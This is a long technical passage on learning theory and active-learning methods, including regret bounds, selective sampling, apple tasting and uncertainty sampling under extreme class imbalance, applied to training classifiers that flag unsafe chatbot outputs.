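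These are upper bounds, so the actual regret could be much lower. The matching lower bound is for the hardest sequences, which may not resemble moderation traffic, where most rules are right about most outputs. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound that shrinks when the losses vary less. For any algorithm, there is a sequence on which the regret is at least 0.36T√(α ln(N − 1)/m), where α reflects the amount of variation. An error that happens once in 1,000 outputs has a variance of about 0.001. Using that value for α gives a bound of about 300 errors, so even on these easier sequences no algorithm could guarantee a regret below 30% of the number of unsafe outputs.

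It helps more if the label arrives before the decision, as when the operator holds a reply until someone has read it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* studies queries of this kind and proves that the regret is at most

2 × min{ T√(2 ln N / m), T² ln N / m² }

With 10,000 labels, the first term is smaller, so the bound is still 74,000. With 100,000 labels, the second term is smaller, and the bound drops to about 1,400. It falls below 1,000 at about 118,000 labels, which means holding and reading 12% of all traffic.

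### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

An operator would normally rather block a harmless reply than let a weapon recipe through. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. The theorem applies only when no single loss exceeds 1, so we divide all losses by 100, apply the bound and multiply the result by 100. The regret bound becomes 3.7 million. Never flagging anything now gives a total loss of 100,000, so the bound is still 37 times as large, because the higher loss for a miss multiplies both figures by 100.

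Weighting misses more heavily does change which rule is best. Take the detector from the first section, with 80% recall. Over a million outputs at 0.1% prevalence, it misses 200 unsafe outputs and raises about 16,100 false alarms. If all errors count equally, its loss is 16,300, compared with 1,000 for never flagging. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, its loss is 36,100, compared with 100,000 for never flagging. The detector is then better by about 64,000, but a guarantee with 3.7 million of slack can't ensure that the monitor learns to use it.

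The operator could buy more labels. If each label costs 1, the sum of the label costs and the regret bound is smallest at about 326,000 labels, where it is about 977,000. That is nearly ten times the cost of never flagging anything.

### Asking only when the answer could go either way

Random labels mostly go to obviously harmless outputs. Selective sampling tries to avoid this by requesting a label only when the monitor is unsure. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) defines "unsure" precisely, using a confidence interval.

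Each output is a vector x of d features, with length at most 1. Dekel and colleagues assume that the probability of one of the two labels, here "unsafe", is

(1 + u·x) / 2

for some fixed vector u that the monitor does not know, also of length at most 1. If u·x is 1 the output is certainly unsafe, if it is −1 the output is certainly safe, and if it is 0 the label is a coin flip. The algorithm keeps an estimate w of u, and a matrix A that starts as the identity and records which directions it has asked about. For each output it does the following:

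1. Compute the score s = w·x, and flag the output if s is positive.
2. Compute a half-width h, where h² = xᵀA⁻¹x × (1 + 4S + 36 ln(t/δ)). Here t is the number of outputs so far, δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail, and S is a sum over past queries that grows slowly.
3. Request the label if the interval from s − h to s + h contains zero.
4. If a label arrives, update w and add xxᵀ to A. Otherwise discard the output.

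The term xᵀA⁻¹x distinguishes this algorithm from uncertainty sampling. For an output whose feature vector has length 1, the term is about 1/n if the vector lies in a direction with n labels, and 1 if that direction has no labels. Suppose the monitor has 1,000 labels, all of them safe, in a direction that represents polite customer-service replies. A new reply has 0.9 of that feature and 0.44 of another that the monitor has never seen, perhaps the name of an unusual chemical. Its score is about −0.9, so uncertainty sampling would put it near the back of the queue. But the unfamiliar feature raises xᵀA⁻¹x to about 0.19, and with δ = 5% the interval's half-width is more than 8. The interval therefore contains zero, and the algorithm requests a label.

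The same formula shows how cautious the algorithm is. After 1,000 outputs, 36 ln(t/δ) is about 357. The true value of u·x never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the algorithm can't skip anything until h falls below about 1, which takes more than 350 labels in each direction.

For any γ above 0, let T_γ be the number of outputs for which u·x is between −γ and γ, in other words the ones whose labels are nearly coin flips. With probability at least 1 − δ,

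regret ≤ γT_γ + O((d ln T + ln(T/δ)) / γ)

number of labels ≤ T_γ + O(d² ln²(T/δ) / γ²)

If no output has a near-even chance of being unsafe, T_γ is zero for some fixed γ, and both quantities grow only logarithmically with T. Unlike earlier analyses of similar algorithms, which covered only sequences fixed in advance, this analysis also covers an adversary who reacts to the monitor's past decisions, as a persistent user might.

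For a rare class, however, the constants matter. Dekel and colleagues' full regret bound includes the term 144 ln(T/δ)/γ. For a million outputs and δ = 5%, this term is more than 2,400 for any useful γ, even with only one feature. A classifier that never flags anything would make only 1,000 mistakes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner does better.

The bound also counts misses and false alarms equally. It compares the monitor with a rule that flags an output when "unsafe" is the more likely label. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being unsafe. The decision boundary then moves to u·x = −0.98, so a query rule centred on zero selects the wrong outputs to label. Moving the centre is easy, but the theorem would need a new proof.

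Most importantly, the interval is valid only if the labels follow the formula above, with the same u throughout. Under that assumption, Dekel and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, s is within h of u·x for every output from the third onwards. Labels affect h only by changing which outputs the algorithm queries, so h shrinks as queries accumulate even if the labels contradict the formula. If the operator tightens its policy after 10,000 labels, the monitor may already have narrow intervals in the familiar directions and may never request the labels that would reveal the change.

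The model also fits rare classes poorly. At 0.1% prevalence, the average of u·x is −0.998. Since x and u have length at most 1, nearly every x must lie very close to −u (the average squared distance is at most 0.004). Even outputs as different as a recipe and a piece of computer code would need almost the same features. Kernels let the algorithm replace u·x with a nonlinear function, which makes the model more flexible, but the true function must still belong to the chosen family.

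*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) defines a width for much more general families of functions. The width is the largest difference, on the new output, between the monitor's current prediction and that of any function that stays close to the monitor's past predictions on the outputs it queried. This is a graded version of CAL's disagreement test, and it is just as impractical for neural networks.

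*Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (2021) adapts confidence intervals for linear models to neural networks. It builds on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of extremely wide networks. As such a network trains, its output changes almost as if it were a linear model whose features were fixed at the start. This approximation requires a network so wide that training barely changes its internal features. Moderation classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model and change its features a good deal during training, so the theory doesn't show that intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

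### When nobody reviews what the monitor passes

So far, the monitor could request a label for any output. In many systems, however, reviewers read only the outputs that the monitor flags, and the rest go straight to the user. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies learning with this kind of feedback. It is named after the problem of sorting apples when the only way to find out whether one is good is to taste it. For a monitor, flagging an output is the equivalent of tasting. A reviewer corrects a false alarm on reading it, but a miss produces no label, so a monitor that wrongly passes one kind of unsafe output can keep doing so forever.

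Suppose outputs come in a very large number of kinds, exactly one of which is unsafe, and one labelled example is enough to recognise that kind. A monitor that receives every label can pass everything until its first miss and flag that kind from then on, so it makes only one mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, the same monitor would never find out about the miss, because it receives labels only for the outputs it flags.

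The classifier therefore has to flag some outputs it believes are safe. If it flags each such output with probability p, it raises about pT false alarms over T outputs and misses about 1/p unsafe outputs before it flags one. The total is smallest at p = 1/√T, where it is about 2√T. For a million outputs, that means about 1,000 false alarms and up to 1,000 misses.

If a miss counts 100 times as much, the best p rises tenfold, to 1%. The monitor then raises about 10,000 false alarms and misses about 100 unsafe outputs. If the unsafe kind appears 1,000 times, recall is 90%, much better than the label-efficient bound guaranteed. If it appears only 100 times, expected recall is about 37%. The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that one example reveals the rest.

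Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that square-root growth is typical. If some rule in the class is perfect, the number of mistakes over T outputs is of order 1, √T or T, depending on the class. With full feedback, only 1 and T are possible. A constant number is achievable if, for example, there are only 20 kinds of output, because the monitor can learn each kind's label by flagging it once. If no rule is perfect, the regret depends on the class's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when that learner sees every label and some rule is perfect.

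Nearly all earlier algorithms for this setting flagged at random, as in the example above. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that randomness isn't necessary. If some rule classifies every output correctly, a deterministic algorithm makes at most on the order of √(L T log T) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension. This bound holds even against an attacker who can predict every decision the monitor will make.

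A monitor that stores outputs can choose the order in which to judge them. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) find that choosing the order adds a fourth possibility when some rule is perfect, in which the number of mistakes on n outputs grows without limit but no faster than log n. When no rule is perfect, as with noisy labels, the regret is still of order either √n, up to logarithmic factors, or n.

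An operator can leave the apple-tasting setting by sending a random sample of passed outputs to reviewers. This requires more labeling, but the operator doesn't have to block harmless replies to learn about them.

### Errors that nobody can undo

All these bounds add up errors, so a monitor can offset a bad miss with good decisions later. That makes little sense if the miss was a working recipe for a nerve agent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum with a product. The goal is to maximise the product, over all T decisions, of each decision's probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Small risks compound under this objective. A monitor that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999999 on each of a million outputs has only a 37% chance of avoiding it on all of them.

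The agent can ask a mentor, such as a human reviewer, and the mentor's answer arrives in time to determine the action. The agent never observes the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. Ordinary online learning requires only that average regret go to zero as the number of outputs, T, grows, but here total regret must go to zero, and so must the share of outputs that the agent asks about.

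Neither is possible without some way to learn from similar cases. Plaut and colleagues make an assumption called local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a case at distance r from the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is within L × r of what it would be with the mentor's own choice for the current case, where L is a constant. Their example is that if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too.

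Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, in the worst case the regret grows without limit and the chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, even if the mentor never causes one. To prove this, they divide the inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action in each by a coin flip, so an answer in one section gives no information about another.

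With a million inputs, 10,000 questions and L = 1, the proof uses 100,000 sections. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of them, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only about 0.0000025 to the chance of catastrophe, because the sections are small, but after half a million wrong guesses the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 29%. With 100 million inputs and 100,000 questions, it is about 2%.

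The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour is arbitrarily complicated. If the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite Littlestone dimension, both goals become achievable. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also somewhat random, so that an adversary can't pick each one exactly. The algorithm runs Hedge with occasional random queries to the mentor, as in label-efficient prediction. Before taking the action Hedge proposes, it also finds the nearest past input for which the mentor chose that action, and queries the mentor if that input is too far from the current one. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and local generalization keeps the loss from each mistake small.

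The rates depend on n, the dimension of the input space. The table shows their main factors for a million inputs, leaving out constants, logarithms and other terms.

| Dimensions n | Share of inputs with a question, T^(−1/(4n+2)) | Regret factor, T^(−1/(2n+1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

Classifiers often represent text as vectors with hundreds of dimensions, and at that size the guarantee amounts to requesting labels for nearly every output. Real text may vary along far fewer dimensions, which could make the true rates better, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

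The later paper on irreversible dynamics reduces the share at ten dimensions from 72% to about 53%. It also covers agents whose actions affect what they see next, with no resets and no prior knowledge. For these agents, the gap between their total reward and the mentor's and the number of questions they ask both grow more slowly than T.

Both papers leave open how to tell in practice that an input is unfamiliar. The algorithm doesn't require the value of L, but it does require a distance measure under which similar cases carry similar risks. Changing one quantity in a set of chemical instructions can turn a harmless reply into a dangerous one while barely changing its numerical representation. Plaut and colleagues suggest using existing methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but say it is an open question whether those methods measure the right kind of distance. They also prove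 that the positive result fails without local generalization, even for simple mentor policies and partly random inputs. The guarantee therefore depends on a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, much as the guarantee for selective sampling depends on a valid confidence interval.

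## Does uncertainty sampling find the rare class?

The theory doesn't settle how uncertainty sampling behaves in practice when one class is rare, and experimental results seem to conflict. In some experiments, the items nearest the decision boundary included a much higher proportion of the rare class than the pool did. In others, uncertainty sampling mostly selected items from the common class. Differences in what a score of 0.5 meant explain much of this conflict. The rare classes in these experiments were news topics, duplicate questions, photographs and planets, and none of the experiments used AI outputs.

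### Experiments in which the labels were balanced

In *Learning on the Border* (2007), Ertekin, Huang and colleagues argued that active learning can solve class imbalance by itself. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to make the margin, the gap between the two classes, as wide as possible. Only the training items inside the margin or on its edge, called support vectors, affect the boundary. Nearly everything far from the boundary belongs to the common class, but the classes overlap inside the margin, so the mix there should be more even.

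In tests on 18 datasets, the common class outnumbered the rare one by between about 4 and 42 to 1, but among the support vectors the ratio was only between 1.4 and 4.3 to 1. With between 7% and 42% of the labels, active learning performed about as well as an SVM trained on all of them. Discarding common items at random until the ratio was the same gave significantly worse classifiers, so balance alone didn't explain the result. On a census dataset with some of the rare class removed, active learning did best early on and got worse as it labelled the remaining items.

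Rarer classes call for caution for two reasons. First, an SVM's equations require the support vectors on each side of the boundary to have the same total weight, which favours balance between the classes however imbalanced the data is. Second, to save computing time, Ertekin and colleagues searched only 59 random items at each step and labelled the one nearest the boundary. At 0.1% prevalence, 59 random outputs have only a 6% chance of including an unsafe one.

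*On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) studied much rarer classes. One task was to find pairs of Quora questions that mean the same thing, and about one in 300,000 of the 38 billion pairs in the pool was a match. The other task, WikiQA, was to find sentences that answer a question, and about one question-sentence pair in 53,000 was a match.

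Their classifier used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each text into a vector, and scored each pair by how similar its two vectors were. A fast nearest-neighbour search could therefore find the high-scoring pairs without scoring all 38 billion. The seed set was the 2,048 pairs that BERT rated most similar before any training. Uncertainty sampling then chose the remaining pairs to label over several rounds, each 50% larger than the last. The experiment simulated the labelling by taking labels from existing datasets.

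They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 100% if the classifier ranks every match above every non-match.

| Method | Quora matches found, of 232,100 labels | Quora average precision | WikiQA matches found, of 16,640 labels | WikiQA average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Most similar pairs before training | 16,422 | 25.1% | 169 | 8.2% |
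| Highest score, updated each round | 103,181 | 32.4% | 757 | 15.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |

On the Quora task, 38% of the pairs that uncertainty sampling selected for labeling were matches, compared with 0.0003% of the pool. With 16,640 labels, it outperformed the best fixed selection with 232,100, about 14 times as many. The reported average precision is probably too low, because when Mussmann and colleagues checked apparent false alarms among similar Quora pairs by hand, only 32% were real mistakes. The rest were matches not marked in the dataset.

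### Experiments in which the common class took most of the labels

Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022) reported the opposite in *GALAXY*. They built eight image-classification tasks, each dominated by one large "other" class. Uncertainty sampling selected mostly images from that class, and the neural network learned slowly. In the most extreme task, 500 of 50,000 images belonged to the rare class. Training started with 100 randomly chosen labeled images and added 100 per round, up to about 5,000.

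Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification*, found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed 70% of the images from half of the classes. The images that standard active-learning methods chose to label followed the pool's imbalance, and the imbalance grew from round to round. Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, attribute such failures to overfitting the first decision boundary, which keeps the search from exploring the rest of the pool.

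More recent comparisons are also split. In 2025, Bui and colleagues compared methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with some common and some rare classes. Methods that pick varied items were more accurate than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They say uncertainty sampling chose a biased sample because its scores were uncalibrated. Their own calibrated rule did better than the other uncertainty rules, and combining it with clustering to add variety did best.

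Methods that seek varied batches did less well in the GALAXY experiments, where their batches had about the same class mix as the pool. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has ten visually distinct classes, so a varied batch will include most of them. If one huge class contains nearly every kind of image, a varied batch will mostly contain different kinds of image from that class. Chatbot traffic is closer to the second case, since harmless replies cover almost every subject.

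Uncertainty sampling worked better in *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance* (El-Kholy and Hayman, 2026). Of the 5,576 planets in the catalogue, 70 (1.3%) were labelled potentially habitable. Uncertainty sampling needed substantially fewer labels than random sampling to approach the performance of a classifier trained on the full labelled data. The task was fairly easy, though, because the labels came from simple criteria such as a planet's size and orbit, and the classifier's inputs included many of the same quantities and an index of similarity to Earth that overlaps with the criteria.

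### What a score of 0.5 should mean

By definition, half of the outputs that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.5 are unsafe, however rare unsafe outputs are in the pool. Rarity changes only how many outputs get that score.

Suppose a pool of 100,000 outputs contains 1,000 unsafe ones, and a calibrated classifier gives these scores:

| Score | Outputs | Average score | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
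| Below 0.1 | 98,460 | 0.002 | 196 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 700 | 0.20 | 140 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 240 | 0.75 | 180 |
| Above 0.9 | 400 | 0.96 | 384 |

The 100 outputs nearest to 0.5 all come from the middle band, so about half of them are unsafe, 50 times the share in the pool. A batch of 1,140 would use up every output between 0.1 and 0.9. Only 420 of these (37%) are unsafe, because more of the extra outputs come from the safe side of 0.5. So even with perfect calibration, a large batch will contain mostly safe outputs once the outputs near 0.5 run out.

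An early classifier may not score any outputs near 0.5. If it is calibrated and its highest score is 0.05, at most 5% of the most uncertain outputs are unsafe. If it scores every output at 0.01, uncertainty sampling is the same as random sampling.

When the classifier's scores are wrong, uncertainty sampling can find no more unsafe outputs than random sampling would. Suppose the team trains the classifier on a seed set that is half unsafe, but only 1% of the pool is unsafe. Without a correction, the classifier overstates the odds that an output is unsafe by a factor of 99. An output with a 1% chance of being unsafe then scores 0.5, and one with a 50% chance scores 0.99. The 100 outputs nearest to 0.5 would include about one unsafe output, the same as a random sample of 100.

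When uncertainty sampling selects a batch of mostly safe outputs, the scores are wrong or the pool has too few outputs near 0.5. The operator can tell which by comparing the batch's average score with the share that annotators mark unsafe. If the average score is 0.48 and annotators find three unsafe outputs in 100, the scores are wrong, because calibrated scores would have produced about 48, give or take 10. If the average score is 0.04, three is about what we should expect, and the problem is that the pool has too few outputs near 0.5.

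Inaccurate scores can also produce a batch full of unsafe outputs. Suppose the classifier's scores are too low, so that outputs with a 90% chance of being unsafe score 0.5. Annotators would find about 90 unsafe outputs in a batch of 100, but outputs with a 50% chance of being unsafe would score about 0.1 and be labeled much later. Comparing scores with labels in the batch also can't reveal unsafe outputs that the classifier confidently scores as safe, because those outputs aren't in the batch.

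Both explanations fit parts of the experiments. Uncertainty sampling found 71% of the 1,040 matches in the WikiQA pool used by Mussmann and colleagues. Only 4.5% of the labels they collected were matches, but the pool had so few that no method could have exceeded 6.3% with that many labels. Similarly, in the most imbalanced task of Zhang and colleagues, the 500 rare images could make up at most a tenth of the 5,000 labels.

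When Mussmann and colleagues tried a different seed set for the Quora task, the classifier's scores were wrong at first. The seed set came from the original Quora dataset, in which matches are far more common than in the pool. Nearly all the pairs that the classifier was unsure about in the early rounds were non-matches, so uncertainty sampling found very few new matches. But labeling non-matches that had scored 0.5 helped to lower the scores of similar pairs, and the classifier eventually reached about the same average precision as with the other seed set. It had 232,100 labels, though, and a team with 2,000 might run out before the scores improve enough.

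Mussmann and colleagues also took a step that few others took to improve the uncertainty estimates. At the end of each round, they froze the text vectors and retrained only the two numbers that convert similarity into a probability.

The training method in the GALAXY experiments may have made the rare-class scores too high. To stop the network from ignoring the rare class, Zhang and colleagues weighted each class in inverse proportion to its number of labels. A model that fitted this weighted objective perfectly would score an image at 0.5 when its real chance of being in the rare class equaled that class's share of the labels. If 5% of the labels were on rare images, about 5% of the images scored 0.5 would be rare. We can't be sure that this caused the result, since the network trained for 500 passes and probably fitted nearly every label, which weakens the effect of the weights. But this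 weighting is common when a class is rare, and a team that uses it shouldn't read 0.5 as an even chance.

### How GALAXY balances a batch

Zhang and colleagues designed GALAXY to work without trusting the position of 0.5. It uses the classifier's scores only to put the pool in order, and looks for the place in that order where the labels change. With two classes, it works like this:

1. Label a random batch, train the network and rank the pool from the highest score to the lowest.
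2. Find the two labelled outputs with opposite labels that are closest together in the ranking.
3. Label the output halfway between them, and keep halving the gap until two neighbours have opposite labels. The place between them is a cut.
4. Look for other pairs with opposite labels that have no known cut between them, and do the same for those. An imperfect ranking will have several cuts.
5. When no such pairs remain, label the outputs around the cuts, working outwards on both sides.
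6. When the batch is full, retrain the network, rank the pool again and start the next batch.

Suppose the output ranked 20th is labelled unsafe and the one ranked 1,044th is labelled safe, with 1,023 unlabelled outputs between them. The first 30 outputs in the ranking are actually unsafe and the rest are safe, so ten of the 1,023 are unsafe. GALAXY first labels ranks 532, 276, 148, 84, 52 and 36, which are all safe. The next four labels are unsafe at rank 28, safe at 32, unsafe at 30 and safe at 31, which locates the boundary between unsafe and safe outputs after ten labels. If GALAXY uses 12 more labels, six on each side of the boundary, the batch of 22 contains eight unsafe outputs and 14 safe ones.

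Uncertainty sampling would do about as well if the score crossed 0.5 near rank 30. But if the scores were too high and crossed 0.5 near rank 500, all 22 labels would go to safe outputs. GALAXY would choose the same batch in both cases because the ranking is the same.

The main theorem covers a ranking with a single cut and no wrong labels. It assumes that the first z steps of the search all find safe outputs, leaving n′ candidates, and that every possible number of unsafe outputs among those candidates, from 1 to n′ − 1, is equally likely. The expected number of unsafe labels, divided by the expected number of safe labels, is then at least

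(½ log₂ n′) / (z + ½ log₂ n′)

In the example, z is 6 and n′ is 15, so the bound is about 0.25, or one unsafe label for every four safe ones. The region between the two original labels could contain at most 14 unsafe outputs out of 1,023. If GALAXY then labels B′ more outputs around the cut (with B′ less than n′), on average at least about a quarter of them are unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues prove only that the ratio for uncertainty sampling can be zero in the worst case, when a score of 0.5 falls far enough inside the safe part of the ranking. This doesn't contradict Ertekin and colleagues or Mussmann and colleagues, because a calibrated classifier wouldn't put a score of 0.5 there. The assumption that safe and unsafe outputs are, on average, equally common among the remaining candidates is also generous, because when unsafe outputs are very rare, only one or two may be left.

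Another theorem allows for wrong labels. If each label in a region of n outputs is wrong with probability δ/⌈log₂ n⌉, a similar bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 1,023 outputs in the example, an error rate of 1% means the bound holds with probability at least 90%, because the search for the cut takes about ten labels and there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

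In the experiments, GALAXY performed best on the tasks that Zhang and colleagues highlight. To reach 92% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on house numbers from street photographs, it needed 1,700 labels, while the next-best method needed 2,500. To reach 66% on one of the CIFAR-100 tasks, GALAXY needed 1,600 labels and the next-best method needed 2,200. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the pool itself, including the labelled images, so a method also got credit for rare images whose labels the network had already seen.

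GALAXY uses binary search, so it needs at least one labelled unsafe output before it can start, and at 0.1% prevalence its 100 random labels will usually include none. Each label also determines which output to label next, so several annotators can't work through a batch in parallel. And if the classifier ranks an unsafe output among thousands of safe ones, GALAXY will find it only by luck.

### Asking for a balanced batch

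Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues add a term for balance to the selection rule. Their method chooses the batch that minimises

−(total entropy of the batch) + λ × (distance from the class counts needed)

where λ sets the importance of balance. The method can't know the labels in advance, so it estimates the class counts by adding up the classifier's probabilities. A larger λ makes the batch more balanced but lowers its entropy, so the operator pays for balance with less uncertain items.

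With only two classes, this term may do nothing at first. A batch of 100 outputs that all score 0.5 has an estimated 50 unsafe outputs, so it already counts as balanced, even if only two are unsafe. The term can correct for this in the next round because its target takes account of the labels annotators have given. If the seed set had 50 outputs of each class and the first batch had two unsafe outputs and 98 safe ones, the target for the next batch is 98 unsafe and two safe. The method then has to choose outputs that score close to 1, so it becomes a search for likely positives.

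Adding the balance term to entropy sampling raised accuracy modestly, by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the images removed from half the classes, and by 1.3 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-100. These runs started from a balanced seed set of 10% of the data, about 500 images for each class of CIFAR-10. A team looking for rare unsafe outputs would have far fewer examples of them, so the method might help more or might have too little data to work.

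### Asking for the outputs most likely to be unsafe

A simpler approach is to label the outputs with the highest scores. In the table of score bands, the top 100 would include at least 96 unsafe outputs. Like GALAXY, this rule depends only on the ranking, so inflating all the scores doesn't affect it. It is attractive early on, when the team has very few unsafe examples. The operator also learns about each unsafe output it finds.

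The classifier learns less from the highest-scoring outputs, however. Most of them resemble unsafe examples that it already recognises, and few help it locate the boundary between safe and unsafe. In experiments by Mussmann and colleagues, choosing the highest scores found more matches than uncertainty sampling on both tasks, but average precision was the same on Quora and five percentage points lower on WikiQA. Zhang and colleagues also found that this rule collected more of the rare class than GALAXY did but gave lower balanced accuracy. They measured accuracy on the pool, which should have favoured a rule that finds many rare images, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the labels were less useful.

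In another comparison, Mussmann and colleagues gave the classifier the same numbers of matches and non-matches as uncertainty sampling had collected, but drew both at random from their classes. Average precision on Quora fell from 32.5% to 19.0%. Using every match in the training pool and an equal number of random non-matches raised it only to 22.2%. The advantage of uncertainty sampling therefore came largely from its choice of examples from the common class, which were non-matches that looked like matches. For a safety classifier, the equivalent might be a pharmacist's warning about dangerous doses, which is a far more useful safe example than another cake recipe.

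That advantage didn't fully carry over to another classifier. Mussmann and colleagues used the same Quora labels to train a version of BERT that reads both questions together. Its average precision was 8.9% with the labels from uncertainty sampling and 16.4% with the random draws of the same size and balance. A team that expects to replace its classifier may therefore benefit less from labels chosen to suit the old one.

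Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, combine the two rules. Theirs takes outputs that score at least 0.5 first, starting with those closest to 0.5, and only then takes the rest, from the highest score down. The four replies from the first section show how the rules differ:

| Score | Uncertainty sampling | Highest score | Positive-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
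| 0.30 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Zaher and colleagues tested their rule on image search, where a user starts with one example of what they want and five of what they don't, then labels ten images in each of up to 25 rounds. The classes, which included rare plant species, made up from about 4% down to 0.001% of the images. The researchers measured both the quality of the classifier and coverage, which they assessed by splitting each class into 32 clusters of similar images and counting how many the search had reached. They report that their rule consistently beat strong alternatives on both measures.

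The positive-first rule still depends on accurate scores, but it works much better when they are too low than when they are too high. If an output with a 1% chance of being unsafe scores 0.5, the rule starts with outputs just above that score, and nearly all of them are safe. If no output reaches 0.5, which is likely when the scores are too low, it becomes the highest-score rule and still selects the outputs most likely to be unsafe.

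### Why the metric changes the verdict

Whether active learning appears to help also depends on how researchers count errors. Suppose one detector learned from random labels and another from labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. Both screen 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are unsafe:

| | Random labels | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught | 300 | 800 |
| False alarms | 100 | 900 |
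| Accuracy | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Recall | 30% | 80% |
| Precision | 75% | 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 90% |

Uncertainty sampling has slightly lowered the detector's ordinary accuracy but greatly improved its recall and balanced accuracy. An operator should prefer the detector trained with uncertainty sampling if a miss is worse than 1.6 false alarms, and most operators would consider a missed weapon recipe at least that bad.

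Tifrea, Hill and Yang (2023), in *Improving Class and Group Imbalanced Classification with Uncertainty-Based Active Learning*, use experiments and a theoretical result to argue that uncertainty sampling can help on severely imbalanced data. They accept that it often fails to beat random sampling on average accuracy, as in the high-dimensional result by Țifrea and colleagues. But when they measured accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier did worst, uncertainty sampling was competitive and even outperformed methods designed to improve that accuracy, such as giving more weight to examples from small groups.

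The two findings are compatible because a small subgroup hardly affects the average. In the table above, accuracy on the unsafe outputs rises by 50 percentage points while overall accuracy falls slightly.

Measures that favour the rare class can mislead in the other direction. A detector that is 92% accurate on each class has a balanced accuracy of 92%, but at 1% prevalence its precision is only about 10%, so reviewers would read about nine false alarms for each unsafe output. The make-up of the test set can also hide low precision. Mussmann and colleagues trained four language models on the original Quora dataset, and the best had an F1 of 80% on a test set with many matches. On all possible pairs of questions, none had more than 3.5% precision, even at a threshold that caught just 20% of the matches.

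Whether uncertainty sampling appears to find the rare class also depends on which subgroups researchers measure, because a detector can have good overall recall and still miss one kind of harm entirely. Silcock and Löwe set out to test for this problem in 2026.

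## What happens when the first examples miss some kinds of unsafe output?

If the unsafe examples in the seed set are all weapon recipes, the classifier may learn nothing about encouragement of self-harm and can then give such replies scores near zero. Uncertainty sampling selects those replies last, so annotators may never read them and correct the scores with labels. This problem is usually called the missed cluster effect, a name Lesci and Vlachos trace to work by Schütze and colleagues in 2006.

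### How labelling can get stuck

*Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) gives a small example in which more labels never fix the problem. Outputs lie along a line in four groups, and the classifier is a threshold that flags everything to its right.

| Group, from left to right | Share of outputs | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Safe |
| 2 | 5% | Unsafe |
| 3 | 5% | Safe in the left half, unsafe in the right half |
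| 4 | 45% | Unsafe |

A small random seed set will often contain only outputs from groups 1 and 4. The first threshold then falls inside group 3. From then on, uncertainty sampling selects only outputs from group 3, because they are closest to the threshold, and the threshold settles in the middle of that group. It misses all of group 2, which gives an error of 5%. A threshold between groups 1 and 2 would have half that error, because its only mistakes would be false alarms in the left half of group 3. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse with many features, because a group can go unnoticed in more places.

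CAL and its successors avoid this problem. After that seed set, some of the thresholds they haven't yet ruled out classify group 2 differently from others, so the algorithms request labels from that group.

A well-calibrated classifier can still miss an entire kind of unsafe output. In the previous section's table of score bands, 196 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs scored below 0.1, even though the average score in that band exactly matched the fraction that were unsafe. All 196 could be encouragement of self-harm. Uncertainty sampling could select all 1,140 outputs scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 without reaching any of the 196, whereas 1,140 outputs chosen at random would include about two of them.

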